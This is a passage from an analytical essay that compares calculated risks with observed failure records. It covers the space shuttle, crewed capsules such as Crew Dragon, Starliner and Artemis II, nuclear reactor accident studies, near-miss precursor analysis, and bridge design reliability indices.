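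No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but that record only slightly favours Rocketdyne's estimate over Marshall's. The chance of 135 flights without such a loss is 99 per cent if the risk per flight was 1 in 10,000, as Rocketdyne estimated, and 64 per cent if it was 1 in 300, as Marshall estimated. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would end up giving Rocketdyne's a probability of about 61 per cent. The consultant's higher figure of 2 in 100 does look too pessimistic, because it implies only a 7 per cent chance of a clean record. The 2009 PRA put the risk from the engines at 1 in 652, much closer to Marshall's figure than to Rocketdyne's, but this is also a calculation rather than an observed failure rate, and the engines had changed since 1986.

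### How damage came to count as a safety margin

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the rings, but after several flights engineers found eroded rings or signs that gas had blown past them. When officials considered whether Challenger was safe to fly, they looked at an earlier flight on which gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three.

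Engineers normally use a safety factor to cover unforeseen loads and weaknesses. Feynman compared the eroded O-rings to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was meant to carry. That bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Since the cause of the erosion was unknown, nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight.

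NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was based on a curve fitted to data from a similar material instead of on the physics. The data points lay up to a factor of two above and below the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising for that reason alone. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes in the putty that protected the joint.

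When a flight returned with damaged rings, its safe return was only mildly reassuring, because even a poor joint would survive most flights. The damage was much more informative, because it was very unlikely if the joint worked as designed and quite likely if it did not. NASA's officials gave most weight to the safe return. Feynman found that they often accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it.

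The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group finds a departure from what the design predicts, analyses it, decides it is tolerable, and then uses that decision as the starting point for judging the next departure. In Vaughan's account, each step looks reasonable to people who have already accepted the one before, so nobody has to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives.

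Feynman found much the same pattern in the main engines, where cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. NASA had begun with a Federal Aviation Administration rule that two sample engines must each run for twice the time allowed for a working engine without failing, and the rule counted a crack as a failure. The earliest cracks NASA had found appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and it set the limit for blades at that time rather than half of it. Some later experiments produced cracks after 1,150 seconds. Finally, NASA argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

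### NASA looks back at the early flights

Towards the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to the shuttle as it stood at earlier milestones, using what thirty years of flights had revealed. The model gave a 1 in 12 probability of losing the crew on the first flight. If that is right, the calculations Gerstenmaier described underestimated the risk by a factor of about 40 to 400.

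Hamlin found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a directive from the US workplace safety regulator, far more debris struck the orbiter and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. The first flight affected came at the end of 1998, the year of NASA's most optimistic PRA. Changes after Columbia then cut the risk by about 35 per cent.

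Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed PRA would have given at the time by removing from the same model what the two accidents had taught NASA about boosters and debris. Just before Challenger's last flight, the estimated risk was about five times as high with that knowledge as without it. They attribute such gaps to unknown risks, which are missing from an assessment, and underappreciated risks, which are given too low a probability. Both shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but past successes had made people overconfident, and they had not checked their models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions.

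The factor of five may understate the method's error, because it rests on the assumption that engineers in 1986 would have got everything right except the two dangers that later proved fatal. The real assessments of the 1980s differed by far more than a factor of five.

The figure of 1 in 12 also depends heavily on the model. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the first 25 flights, we would expect about two losses, with a 37 per cent chance of one or none. Exactly one loss in those 25 flights is only about 1.3 times as probable at 1 in 12 as at 1 in 100, so the number of accidents only slightly favours the higher figure. The case for 1 in 12 rests on what engineers later learned about joints and foam. Hindsight could make the estimate too high, because analysts may exaggerate the dangers that killed people, or too low, because they cannot include dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

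Nor did every estimate in spaceflight err on the optimistic side, since some calculations for the Apollo Moon missions were far too pessimistic.

### The first few launches

New launch vehicles fail much more often than established ones. Benjamin and colleagues counted the launches that failed to reach orbit between 1957 and 1999 for 19 launcher families, 15 of which had flown at least five times.

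| Launcher | Failures in first five launches | Failures in all launches |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya (Russia) | 3 | 88 of 1,573 (6%) |
| Atlas (US) | 3 | 39 of 297 (13%) |
| Ariane (Europe) | 2 | 8 of 117 (7%) |
| Delta (US) | 1 | 14 of 271 (5%) |
| Space shuttle (US) | 0 | 1 of 94 (1%) |
| All in the study | 21 of 75 (28%) | 251 of 3,665 (7%) |

Soyuz and Molniya account for 43 per cent of all launches, but leaving them out raises the overall failure rate only from 7 to 8 per cent.

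An engineer who knows the failure rate of every valve and pump can still overlook a design error that appears only when the parts work together. Early flights expose such errors, and engineers then correct them. Delta seems to have benefited from errors exposed by its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk typically halves after about 40 flights. For the shuttle, however, their smooth curve does not show the steps that Hamlin found, and Hamlin's results suggest that flights bring little improvement if nobody acts on the warnings.

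These launch failures are at best a rough guide to the danger for a crew. Most of the rockets carried no people, many flew in the hurried first years of the space race, and a modern capsule, unlike the shuttle, can escape from a failing rocket. Still, the risk estimate for each of a new vehicle's first few flights should probably be much higher than for a flight of the same vehicle once it has matured.

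### Crew Dragon and Starliner

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop capsules that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA required a loss-of-crew probability of no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Spaceflight Now reports that NASA calculated a probability of 1 in 276 for the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, in May 2020. This figure included the reduction in risk from inspections in orbit for debris damage. The estimated chance of failing to reach the station but bringing the crew home safely was 1 in 60.

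Crew Dragon's calculated risk of 1 in 276 was only about 2 per cent below the limit. The range around the shuttle's 2009 estimate spanned a factor of two, and if the uncertainty for Crew Dragon was nearly as large, its true risk could easily have been above the limit. By the rule of three, it would take about 830 flights without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 276. In 2018, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, had listed the loss-of-crew metric among the factors that complicated NASA's certification of the two capsules.

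In March 2019 a Crew Dragon capsule flew to the space station and back without a crew, but the next month it exploded during a ground test of its escape engines. A leaking titanium valve had let propellant into the wrong pipe, and when the system was pressurized, a slug of propellant hit the valve and set off the explosion. Investigators learned something new about how titanium parts can ignite, and SpaceX replaced the valve. The successful flight had not revealed the flaw because a capsule uses those engines only in an emergency. Crew Dragon has since carried astronauts routinely.

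Boeing's Starliner had to meet the same safety requirement. On its first crewed flight, in 2024, part of its propulsion system failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. The crew and ground controllers regained control and docked the spacecraft. NASA then decided Starliner was not safe enough to take its two astronauts home. It came back empty, and they stayed on the station for more than eight months before returning in another spacecraft.

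In February 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, warned against comparing it with those disasters. He based the classification on the cost, about a hundred times the $2 million threshold, and on what could have happened if Starliner had failed to dock. But one article took its headline from what his deputy, Amit Kshatriya, told reporters: *'We almost did have a really terrible day.'*

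This near miss is evidence about the risk, even though a count of deaths alone would record the flight as a success. How strong the evidence is depends on how often such an event kills. Suppose that one in ten losses of control like this would be fatal, and that Starliner had no other dangers. A risk of 1 in 270 would then imply a loss of control about once in 27 flights, or about a 4 per cent chance of one on the first crewed flight. The one in ten is invented, and people would have noticed many other kinds of near miss too, so this is only moderate evidence that the risk was higher than 1 in 270.

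Isaacman faulted the hardware but put much of the blame on NASA's decisions. He said that "Programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", meaning that support for the programme had interfered with judging its safety, much as Feynman had suspected of the shuttle's managers. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that four months later NASA still had no firm date for Starliner's next flight, which will carry no crew.

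### Artemis II

NASA's Artemis programme uses a new rocket, the Space Launch System, to send the Orion capsule towards the Moon. Before Artemis I, an uncrewed test in 2022, NASA put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125, according to Wattles's CNN report *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. Orion came back, but its heat shield had worn away in more than 100 places in ways engineers had not expected. NASA's inspector general counted this among several anomalies that posed "significant risks" to the crew of the next flight (NASA OIG, 2024).

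NASA's engineers concluded that the heat shield material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it until it cracked. They kept the same design for Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with astronauts, but planned a steeper return to avoid the heating that had led to the cracks. Hill, who led the independent team that reviewed the plan, said in The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that he had expected to tell NASA's engineers it would never work, but "happily was surprised they had a better story".

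Other experts disagreed, as Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* describes. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, objected that NASA had not first tested the new return path without a crew. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who took part in NASA's review, thought the risk was acceptable. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, expected the mission to succeed but put the chance of a heat shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Isaacman expressed "full confidence" in the shield.

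This differs from the O-ring case because NASA investigated the damage at length, proposed a physical cause and changed the flight to avoid it. Both decisions, though, meant flying people on a part that had already behaved in a way its designers did not expect.

NASA's managers declined to give an overall risk figure for Artemis II when reporters asked at a briefing in March 2026. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of loss-of-crew figures, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". He guessed that the chance of the mission not going exactly to plan, a much broader category than loss of the crew, was probably worse than 1 in 50 but better than the 1 in 2 of the first flight. NASA had calculated probabilities for individual components and systems. But the one previous launch provided too little data for a realistic figure for the whole vehicle, according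 to *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026).

NASA's safety advisory panel warned in 2014 that the actual risk of the rocket and Orion, especially in early operations, "could be significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk". Benjamin and colleagues quote this warning and want NASA to add a margin to its calculated risks for this reason.

Honeycutt's caution is easier to defend than the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000. But NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and launching implied that the risk was acceptable. Without a number, nobody can later check whether the managers were well calibrated. NASA did have a risk limit for later missions. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives it as 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown for the first two Moon landings, compared with risks of 1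 in 10 for Apollo crews and 1 in 70 for shuttle crews.

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that the shield lost charred material in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

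The safe return is, by itself, weak evidence about who had judged the risk correctly. Suppose an observer had given equal belief, 33 per cent each, to heat shield risks of 1 in 5, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of a safe return was 80 per cent under the first, 98 per cent under the second and 99.9 per cent under the third. After the return, the observer's beliefs should be about 29, 35 and 36 per cent. Belief in even Pope's most pessimistic figure, 1 in 5, falls only slightly, and he had predicted that the mission would probably succeed.

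The condition of the shield is much better evidence than the survival of the crew. NASA's explanation implied that a different return path would produce less cracking, and the number of affected places fell from 103 to nine. That drop would have been a coincidence if the engineers had misunderstood the cause. This should raise confidence in their account of how the shield fails, but it comes from a single return and concerns only one of the things that could kill a crew. NASA has also made the shield material for Artemis III more consistently porous, so the next crew will depend on a version that Artemis II did not test.

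## How did predicted reactor accident rates compare with the accidents?

The three best-known reactor accidents are a fairer test of engineers' predictions than the two fatal shuttle accidents. Nuclear engineers published their main estimate before those reactor accidents, while NASA produced its full risk assessments of the shuttle after both fatal accidents.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Experts estimated very low accident probabilities long before anyone had a formal method of calculating them. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to put the probability near one in a million per reactor-year. The commission also admitted that "no one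 knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

General Electric reached the same figure in 1966 by multiplying the failure rates of three major subsystems, according to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). The company reasoned that each would fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together once in a million years. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

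The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and Saul Levine, a government official, spent three years and $3 million on it. They added up the probabilities of the accident sequences they had identified and got one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They expected about 100 reactors to be running by about 1980, which meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Their estimate is much higher than the 1957 figure, but the two don't conflict, because the 1957 figure was for an accident in which the containment also failed.

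The NRC concedes in its own history of the episode that the study's summary presented the very low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up the Lewis Committee, which found the error bands too narrow. On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement accepting the committee's findings (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the NRC agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to send out the study only with the committee's review and the policy statement.

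The NRC did not abandon the method or offer a better estimate. Its staff could still use such calculations in licensing if they took account of the review. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

### What the analysts had left out

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Benjamin and colleagues mainly blame the control room's inadequate diagnostic equipment. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated the chance that emergency water would not reach the core, but did not include poor instruments as a possible cause.

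In 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, destroyed a reactor while running a test. Analysts call such mistakes errors of commission, because the operators did something harmful rather than forgetting a necessary step. Benjamin and colleagues say that risk analyses of the time did not cover these errors. The Reactor Safety Study had also not examined Chernobyl's design, since it covered only American plants.

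In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 backup diesel generators. Three reactors melted down. Raju points out that if each generator had independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

Benjamin and colleagues class Fukushima as a known risk, and Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as risks that the analyses had missed. On that view, known risks have caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1 in 20,000 that the study predicted, and all the accidents beyond the predicted number come from risks it left out. This result depends on a single accident and on a generous classification of it. Analysts knew that a flood could disable generators, but that doesn't mean they gave the right probability to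 a wave high enough to reach Fukushima's. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call this risk underappreciated.

Siu and colleagues defend probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) against the complaint that it failed to predict Fukushima. They argue that an accident can follow an unlikely sequence without proving the assessment wrong, because the analysts believed every sequence in it was possible. This is reasonable if the analysts had included the sequence and given it a low probability, but it doesn't apply to misleading instruments, which the 1975 assessment omitted.

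### What counts as an accident

By 2012, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Published counts of the accidents in that time differ. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 fuel melt at a British power reactor. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the British accident but counts each of the three Fukushima reactors separately, which makes five. Raju counts those five reactors and three more, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Siu and colleagues also cite a 2011 estimate by Thomas Cochran that includes some experimental reactors.

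| Count | Damaged reactors or accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 10 |
| Cochran | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |

Part of the disagreement is about how to count Fukushima. The 1975 estimate is a frequency per reactor, and each of the three reactors had added its own operating years to the total, so Raju is right to count three accidents when measuring the rate. But a single tsunami wrecked all three, so they provide little more evidence than one accident would. Anyone who treats them as three independent events in a formula will be much too confident of the result.

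Including the smaller accidents is harder to justify. Wheatley and colleagues report that between 10 and 30 fuel elements overheated at Greifswald in 1989 but did not melt. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kilograms of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted in 1969, and the 1980 accident did similar damage. These accidents were warnings, but they are poor evidence against the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which was an estimate of the chance of "melting the core".

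Three accidents is therefore probably the fairest count. At the Reactor Safety Study's 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more is about 4 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the estimate. Rose and Sweeting count one more accident and get a range from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, which excludes it. Whether the record formally contradicts the study therefore depends on how one classifies a fuel melt at a British reactor in 1967.

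Leaving out Chernobyl, by contrast, weakens the evidence against a rate of 1 in 20,000. With two accidents instead of three, the chance of seeing at least that many at that rate rises to about 17 per cent. Chernobyl can arguably be excluded because nobody had claimed that Soviet reactors were as safe as American ones.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted. The lower figure is based on all three accidents. The higher one is based on only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which both happened within the world's first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. But a count that stops soon after an accident tends to give a high rate. If they had stopped at the beginning of 2011, they would have counted two accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years, which is less than 3 times the predicted rate. Their range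 is a sensible guess, but counting accidents can't establish it so precisely.

### Raju's case against one in ten million

The makers of newer reactors have published much lower estimates than the Reactor Safety Study did. Raju reports core damage frequencies of about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear power company gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident in the country at "1-in-infinity".

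Raju uses Bayes' rule to ask how likely it is, given the accidents, that the true frequency is as low as these figures. Let λ be the frequency, *T* the reactor-years of experience and *n* the number of damaged reactors. If accidents are independent and λ is constant, the chance of exactly *n* is

(λ*T*)ⁿ × e^(−λ*T*) / *n*!

Raju starts by treating every value of λ as equally likely, and then updates on the accidents. When λ₀*T* is much smaller than 1, the probability that the true frequency is below some claimed value λ₀ comes to about

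(λ₀*T*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*n* + 1)!

For Kudankulam, λ₀ is 1 in 10 million and *T* is 15,247, so λ₀*T* is about 0.0015. With eight damaged reactors, the formula gives 0.0015⁹ / 362,880, or about 1 in 10³¹. If Fukushima counts as one accident, *n* is 6 and the result is 4 in 10²⁴. Starting from a belief spread evenly over the powers of ten would multiply the first result by about 6,000, which makes no practical difference.

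To allow for progress in safety, Raju then assumes that the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, by up to a factor of 50 overall. The probabilities rise but stay tiny, and the one most favourable to the industry is 2 in 10 billion. Raju concludes from this that the assessments could not be wrong about old reactors but right about new ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because limiting the improvement to 50-fold all but rules out a rate of 1 in 10 million in advance. To reach that rate today, reactors must have started at 1 in 200,000, and a rate that low could hardly have produced the accidents. Nobody had claimed that reactors of the 1970s would melt only once in ten million years. The model doesn't allow for a new design a thousand times safer than the old ones, which is roughly what Westinghouse claims.

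Raju does refute the use of such figures to describe the safety of nuclear power in general. The manufacturers would have to show that an AP1000 is about a thousand times safer than Raju's average for earlier reactors, and the evidence for that has to come from the design.

### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started the project that led to Siu and colleagues' guide. One aim of the project was to answer critics who had compared PRA results with worldwide accident counts. Siu and colleagues respond that anyone relying on such counts treats plants as interchangeable and overlooks improvements in safety.

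Siu and colleagues support this with recent assessments of 61 American reactors. The estimates range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, so a single worldwide rate would be a bad guide to any one of these plants. For new designs, the estimates run from 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000.

But reactors may be less varied than this range implies. A companion paper, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), argues that most existing reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers, and that every major accident had forerunners elsewhere. It roughly estimates that the core damage frequency has been about 1 in 10,000 both in North and Western Europe and in the United States since Three Mile Island. In Eastern Europe it has been about five times as high, even excluding Chernobyl. These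 differences are large enough to matter to a regulator, but far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

Reactors did become safer, but that doesn't justify the 1975 estimate. Rasmussen and Levine assessed the plants of their own time, before anyone had learned from Three Mile Island. If reactors later became much safer, those of 1975 must have been more dangerous than the average over the whole period, which makes the estimate look worse.

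Siu and colleagues' own survey also suggests that the 1975 figure was too low. The survey's average is about 1 in 20,000, the same as in 1975. If that is right for today's plants, and if they are much safer than earlier ones, the risk in 1975 must have been higher than 1 in 20,000. The newer assessments may also cover hazards that the 1975 assessment left out, which would be another reason to think its figure was too low.

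If this reply is right and the record of older plants can't be used to judge the new designs, only the new designs' own record can test the claims about them. By the rule of three, it would take about 6 million reactor-years without core damage to support Westinghouse's figure, or more than 13,000 years for a fleet as large as the world's present one. If the true frequency were 100 times the claimed one, fifty such reactors would still have an accident only about once in 400 years, so even an error that large could go unnoticed for a long time. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between worldwide accident counts and PRA results should make analysts re-examine their methods, and this is probably the best use of those counts.

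### Can anyone know that a reactor is that safe?

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that nobody could know that such a low figure was correct, even if it was. Engineers measure the reliability of most machines by counting failures in service, but for reactors they have to infer it from tests of components and models of how the components interact. The lower the claimed failure rate, the closer to perfect those models have to be, because a small mistake anywhere can throw the estimate off by more than the rate itself.

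They illustrate this with an engineer who is 99.9999999 per cent certain that a reactor will not fail over some period, but only 80 per cent certain that this number is correct. They call this almost nonsensical, because the number should already include that doubt. For a machine with a long service record, one can separate the measured failure rate from the expert's confidence in it. Without that record, the stated reliability itself expresses how far the experts trust their models.

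The AP1000 is their main example. If its normal cooling fails, water from a tank in the roof is meant to pour over the steel vessel that encloses the reactor, while air flows in through openings in the surrounding concrete building and carries the heat away. This needs no outside power, which is an advantage after Fukushima, but the tank holds only enough water for about 72 hours. The new design lowers the calculated risk, but the calculation is harder to trust because engineers have much less experience with this arrangement than with pumps, which they have used for decades. Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, also objected that the openings would make radioactive leaks more likely and more serious.

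The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, had objected that assessments of existing plants assume the plants always meet safety requirements, even though plants report more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assume that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, although embrittlement of the metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to shut down.

Downer and Ramana go further and argue that we should expect reactors to be unreliable, because engineers lack the knowledge to assess a reactor's reliability and need the same knowledge to design a reliable one. This is less convincing, because a designer who doesn't know exactly how strong a pipe must be can make it much thicker than seems necessary, and the result may be very safe even though nobody can say how safe. Their argument is a good reason not to believe a figure of 1 in 2 million, but we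 need evidence from accidents and near misses to estimate the true one.

### The American record

Counting only American reactors avoids judging an American estimate by Soviet and Japanese accidents. Rose and Sweeting give 3,731 US reactor-years up to the end of 2011. The fleet has since shrunk from 104 reactors to 95 (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*), including Palisades in Michigan, which had not yet restarted. That brings the total to roughly 5,100 reactor-years by the end of 2025, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island.

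| True rate | Core melts expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.26 | 23% | 20% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.0 | 64% | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.6 | 92% | 20% |

One core melt is therefore not very surprising if the Reactor Safety Study was right. Exactly one melt is as probable at a rate of 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so the American total is almost no help in deciding which rate is closer to the truth.

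The timing of the accident is more informative, because it happened less than three and a half years after the study came out. By the study's figure of 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors, the chance of a core melt in that time was under 2 per cent, and lower still because fewer than 100 reactors were running. The record since then suggests a lower risk. If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years before the accident, they have run for about 4,600 since without another. The chance of that is only 10 per cent if the risk is 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, but 79 per cent at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000. The simplest explanation is that the risk was well above the estimate in the 1970s and then fell, but a single accident is too little evidence to establish this.

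### Near misses

Precursor studies estimate the frequency of core damage from the many events that could have led to it but did not. For each event, analysts calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. They add these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years include one event with a 1 in 10 chance of core damage and ten events with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The sum is 0.11, which gives a frequency of about 1 in 9,000 reactor-years, although no core was damaged.

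The worst events dominated the total in the early years, according to a memo by the NRC's executive director (Taylor, 1992). A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama made up 93 per cent of the total for 1975, and a loss of feedwater at Rancho Seco in California made up 86 per cent for 1978. Nothing as serious happened in the 1980s, though minor precursors continued at about the same rate. Taylor credited changes made after Three Mile Island, including better operator training and backup feedwater systems that were 5 to 100 times more reliable than before.

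Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the core damage frequency of American plants fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. They cite an NRC estimate of 1 in 430 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, almost 50 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Counting Three Mile Island alone as one full accident would give a rate of about 1 in 500 per reactor-year, so the multiple is weaker evidence against the study than it looks. Wheatley and colleagues object to counting it that way because the stuck valve could have closed. But the Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco events are independent evidence that supports the view that American plants were unusually dangerous in the 1970s.

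For recent years, Wheatley and colleagues find a frequency below 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and few external hazards. This agrees with current PRAs and is the best evidence in their favour, but it isn't fully independent, because analysts use PRA models to work out how close each event came to core damage. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 per cent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

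Precursors can also fail to reveal the risk of rare external disasters. The analysis in Taylor's memo left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. The 2011 tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 kilometres away. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and its staff prevented any core damage. If that line had failed too, several more reactors might have melted down, and no American precursor would have indicated that this could happen.

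The NRC still analyses precursors every year and released its report for 2025 in June 2026. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so one more event of that size would raise that total considerably. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the three-year record high. Hunter finds no statistically significant trend, but the same safeguard failed at Fukushima.

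Regulators still use PRA, mostly to compare risks. When a plant's owner asks to change its equipment or procedures, NRC staff look at how much the change would increase the calculated core damage frequency, and treat an increase of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year as small. Inspectors use similar calculations to grade the problems they find. In the NRC's assessment of performance in 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors reached the highest category and the other five had problems of low safety significance to resolve. Siu and colleagues point out that many errors in a model affect the frequencies before and after a change similarly, so they have less effect on the difference. But the comparison can still be distorted if the change makes the plant more vulnerable to a hazard the model leaves out.

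## How often do bridges, dams and flood defences fail compared with what was calculated?

Bridge failures are easier to count than reactor accidents, because there are so many bridges and some fail every year. *There's No Such Thing as Free Shipping* (Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of bridges in the United States at 624,170. But the failure probabilities that engineers calculate for bridges and buildings usually cover only some of the ways these structures fail, which complicates comparing them with the record.

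### How design codes set a failure probability

A beam fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance, the most it can carry. Engineers know neither exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody can say how heavy the worst traffic jam of the next fifty years will be. Modern design codes therefore treat load and resistance as distributions, each with a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely the values spread. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent, the reliability index is

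β = (μᵣ − μₛ) / √(σᵣ² + σₛ²)

where *r* stands for resistance and *s* for load. The index is the average safety margin divided by the standard deviation of that margin.

Take an invented beam that can carry 195 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The heaviest load it will meet in its lifetime averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15:

β = (195 − 100) / √(400 + 225) = 95 / 25 = 3.8

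A normally distributed quantity falls at least 3.8 standard deviations below its mean about 7 times in 100,000, so the beam has that chance of failing in its lifetime. European code writers recommend a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings. American code writers aimed for 3.5 over 75 years for bridge girders, a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300.

These are nominal failure probabilities, which leave out gross human error and any hazard the code does not model. European code writers warn that the index may not reflect how often structures actually fail, because failures depend heavily on human error. They use it mainly to keep margins consistent, for example between a steel beam and a concrete one. Code committees chose their targets largely by calculating the index for older designs that had served well, rather than by counting collapses.

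The invented beam shows how easily a small mistake can swamp the nominal figure.

| Beam | Index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Average strength 10 per cent lower | 3.0 | 1 in 800 |
| Standard deviation of strength 30 tonnes instead of 20 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| Design error halves the average strength | −0.1 | 54% |

If one beam in 5,000 had the design error in the last row, such errors would cause more failures than all the variation in load and strength that the code allows for.

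### What brings bridges and buildings down

A study by Wardhana and Hadipriono, cited by Jimenez and colleagues, found 503 bridge failures in the United States from 1989 to 2000. The country has roughly 600,000 bridges, so about 1 in 14,000 failed each year. The American target failure probability for girders, spread evenly over 75 years, is about 1 in 320,000 per year. Bridges therefore failed more than 20 times as often as the nominal figure suggests.

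This comparison is rough because most of those bridges were older than the code, the target is for a girder and not a whole bridge, and the 503 failures include bridges that were seriously damaged but did not fall. Floods and scour, the erosion of soil around a bridge's foundations by moving water, caused just over half of the failures. Without those failures, the rate drops to about 1 in 30,000, still about ten times the nominal figure. The other causes included overloading, collisions with trucks, trains and ships, and mistakes in design, construction and maintenance. Engineers can calculate scour and collisions separately, but an index based on traffic loads and the strength of steel does not include them.

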